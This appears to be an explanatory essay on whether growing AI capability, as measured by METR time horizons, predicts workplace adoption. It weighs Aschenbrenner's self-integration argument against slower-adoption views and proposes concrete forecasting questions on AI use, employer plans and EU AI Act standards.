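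The opposing case is that AI, unlike earlier technologies such as the electric motor, could help with its own adoption. An AI system could read a firm's old software, write the code to connect to it, test the result and draft the documents that regulators want. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that today's tools need a lot of tedious integration work, while a future AI could join a company much as a remote employee does. Firms already know how to take on remote staff. If he is right, slow adoption now is poor evidence about later adoption, because use could jump once AI systems can work this way. Competition would also push firms to adopt AI, since those that waited would lose customers to those that did not.

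AI researchers seem to expect a long delay between AI becoming able to do work and being used for it, although their estimates are unstable. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe a 2023 survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The date for full automation had been 2164 a year earlier, and an estimate that moves by 48 years in one year carries little weight.

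Both sides can explain why programmers took up AI quickly, because programmers can adopt a tool without asking many people. They differ about organisations with strict rules and old systems. One test would be to measure, for each generation of AI, the time between a model first doing a task cheaply and reliably and half of hospitals or insurers relying on it for that task. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, this interval would stay at several years or more, even as models improved greatly. If AI can remove the obstacles to its own adoption, the interval should shrink quickly with each generation, most of all where integration had been the main obstacle.

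Nobody publishes such a series. The closest substitute is the Census Bureau's figure for the share of all firms that have built new workflows around AI, which was about 2.7% in the latest special round. If the bureau asked that question every quarter, a sudden acceleration outside the software industry would be evidence for Aschenbrenner's view.

### Does capability predict adoption?

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. This was about an hour in March 2025. According to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

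LEAP's panelists have also underestimated how quickly AI is becoming able to complete longer tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from spring 2026 for a stricter measure, which requires the model to succeed 80% of the time. The best model then managed tasks of 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR estimated 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The median expert gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. If the stricter measure grows as fast as the usual one, doubling every 3.6 months, it would rise from 3.1 hours to eight in about five months, or around October 2026.

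AI adoption has grown much more slowly than AI ability. The time horizon rose about 27-fold between March 2025 and November 2026, while the share of work hours that AI assists rose by about half over a similar length of time. Use at work fell between May and August 2026, while models were still improving. Any two series that rise over the same period will be correlated, so the upward trend in both is weak evidence that one drives the other. A better test would check whether unusually large jumps in ability come before unusually large jumps in use, but the worker survey has only about nine quarterly results so far.

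METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, so the time horizon should predict use by programmers better than use by nurses or teachers. Sarma and colleagues recommend it as one of several signs of sudden gains in ability, and suggest that planners reconsider their assumptions when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. That is a sensible trigger for safety rules, which have to be ready before people misuse a new ability, but it would probably give too many false alarms for workplace rules and training.

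### Three questions a forecaster could ask now

A usable question needs a public source, a threshold and a date. The three questions below cover AI use, workplace rules and the law.

| Subject | Question | What settles it | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Will generative AI assist with at least 9% of American work hours in the fourth quarter of 2027? | The first figure FRED publishes for that quarter | 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026 |
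| Rules at work | Will the share of American employees who use AI at work exceed the share whose employer has communicated a clear plan for it by at least 33 points? | Gallup's first survey between July and December 2027 that reports both | 27 points in August 2026 |
| Law | Will the EU's Official Journal list harmonised standards for every high-risk requirement in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act by 30 June 2027? | The journal on that date | The standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline |

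The 9% threshold lies between the two trends calculated above, so reaching it would mean growth is still compounding. Using the first published figure prevents later revisions from changing the answer. One quarter's result can be noisy, so a careful forecaster would also ask about the next quarter.

A 33-point difference in the Gallup question would mean that at least a third of all employees use AI without a clear plan from their employer. The difference was 18 points in 2025 and grew by 9 points in about a year, and reaching 33 would require somewhat slower growth. A change in Gallup's wording should cancel the forecasting question, because the Census Bureau's experience shows that new wording alone can shift a result by several points.

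A "no" on the EU standards question would be the warning. Companies would still lack the technical guidance they need about five months before the high-risk duties start to apply in December 2027, making another postponement more likely. The Commission could publish interim guidance in the meantime.

Sarma and colleagues also recommend asking conditional questions, which are more useful to decision-makers. A panel could answer the question about work hours twice, first assuming that METR reports a public model with a time horizon of at least 100 hours by June 2027, and then assuming that it does not. On the current trend, models would reach about 100 hours around then. If panelists gave nearly the same probability both times, they would be forecasting that greater ability makes little difference to use within a few months. The result at the end of 2027 would begin to test that forecast.
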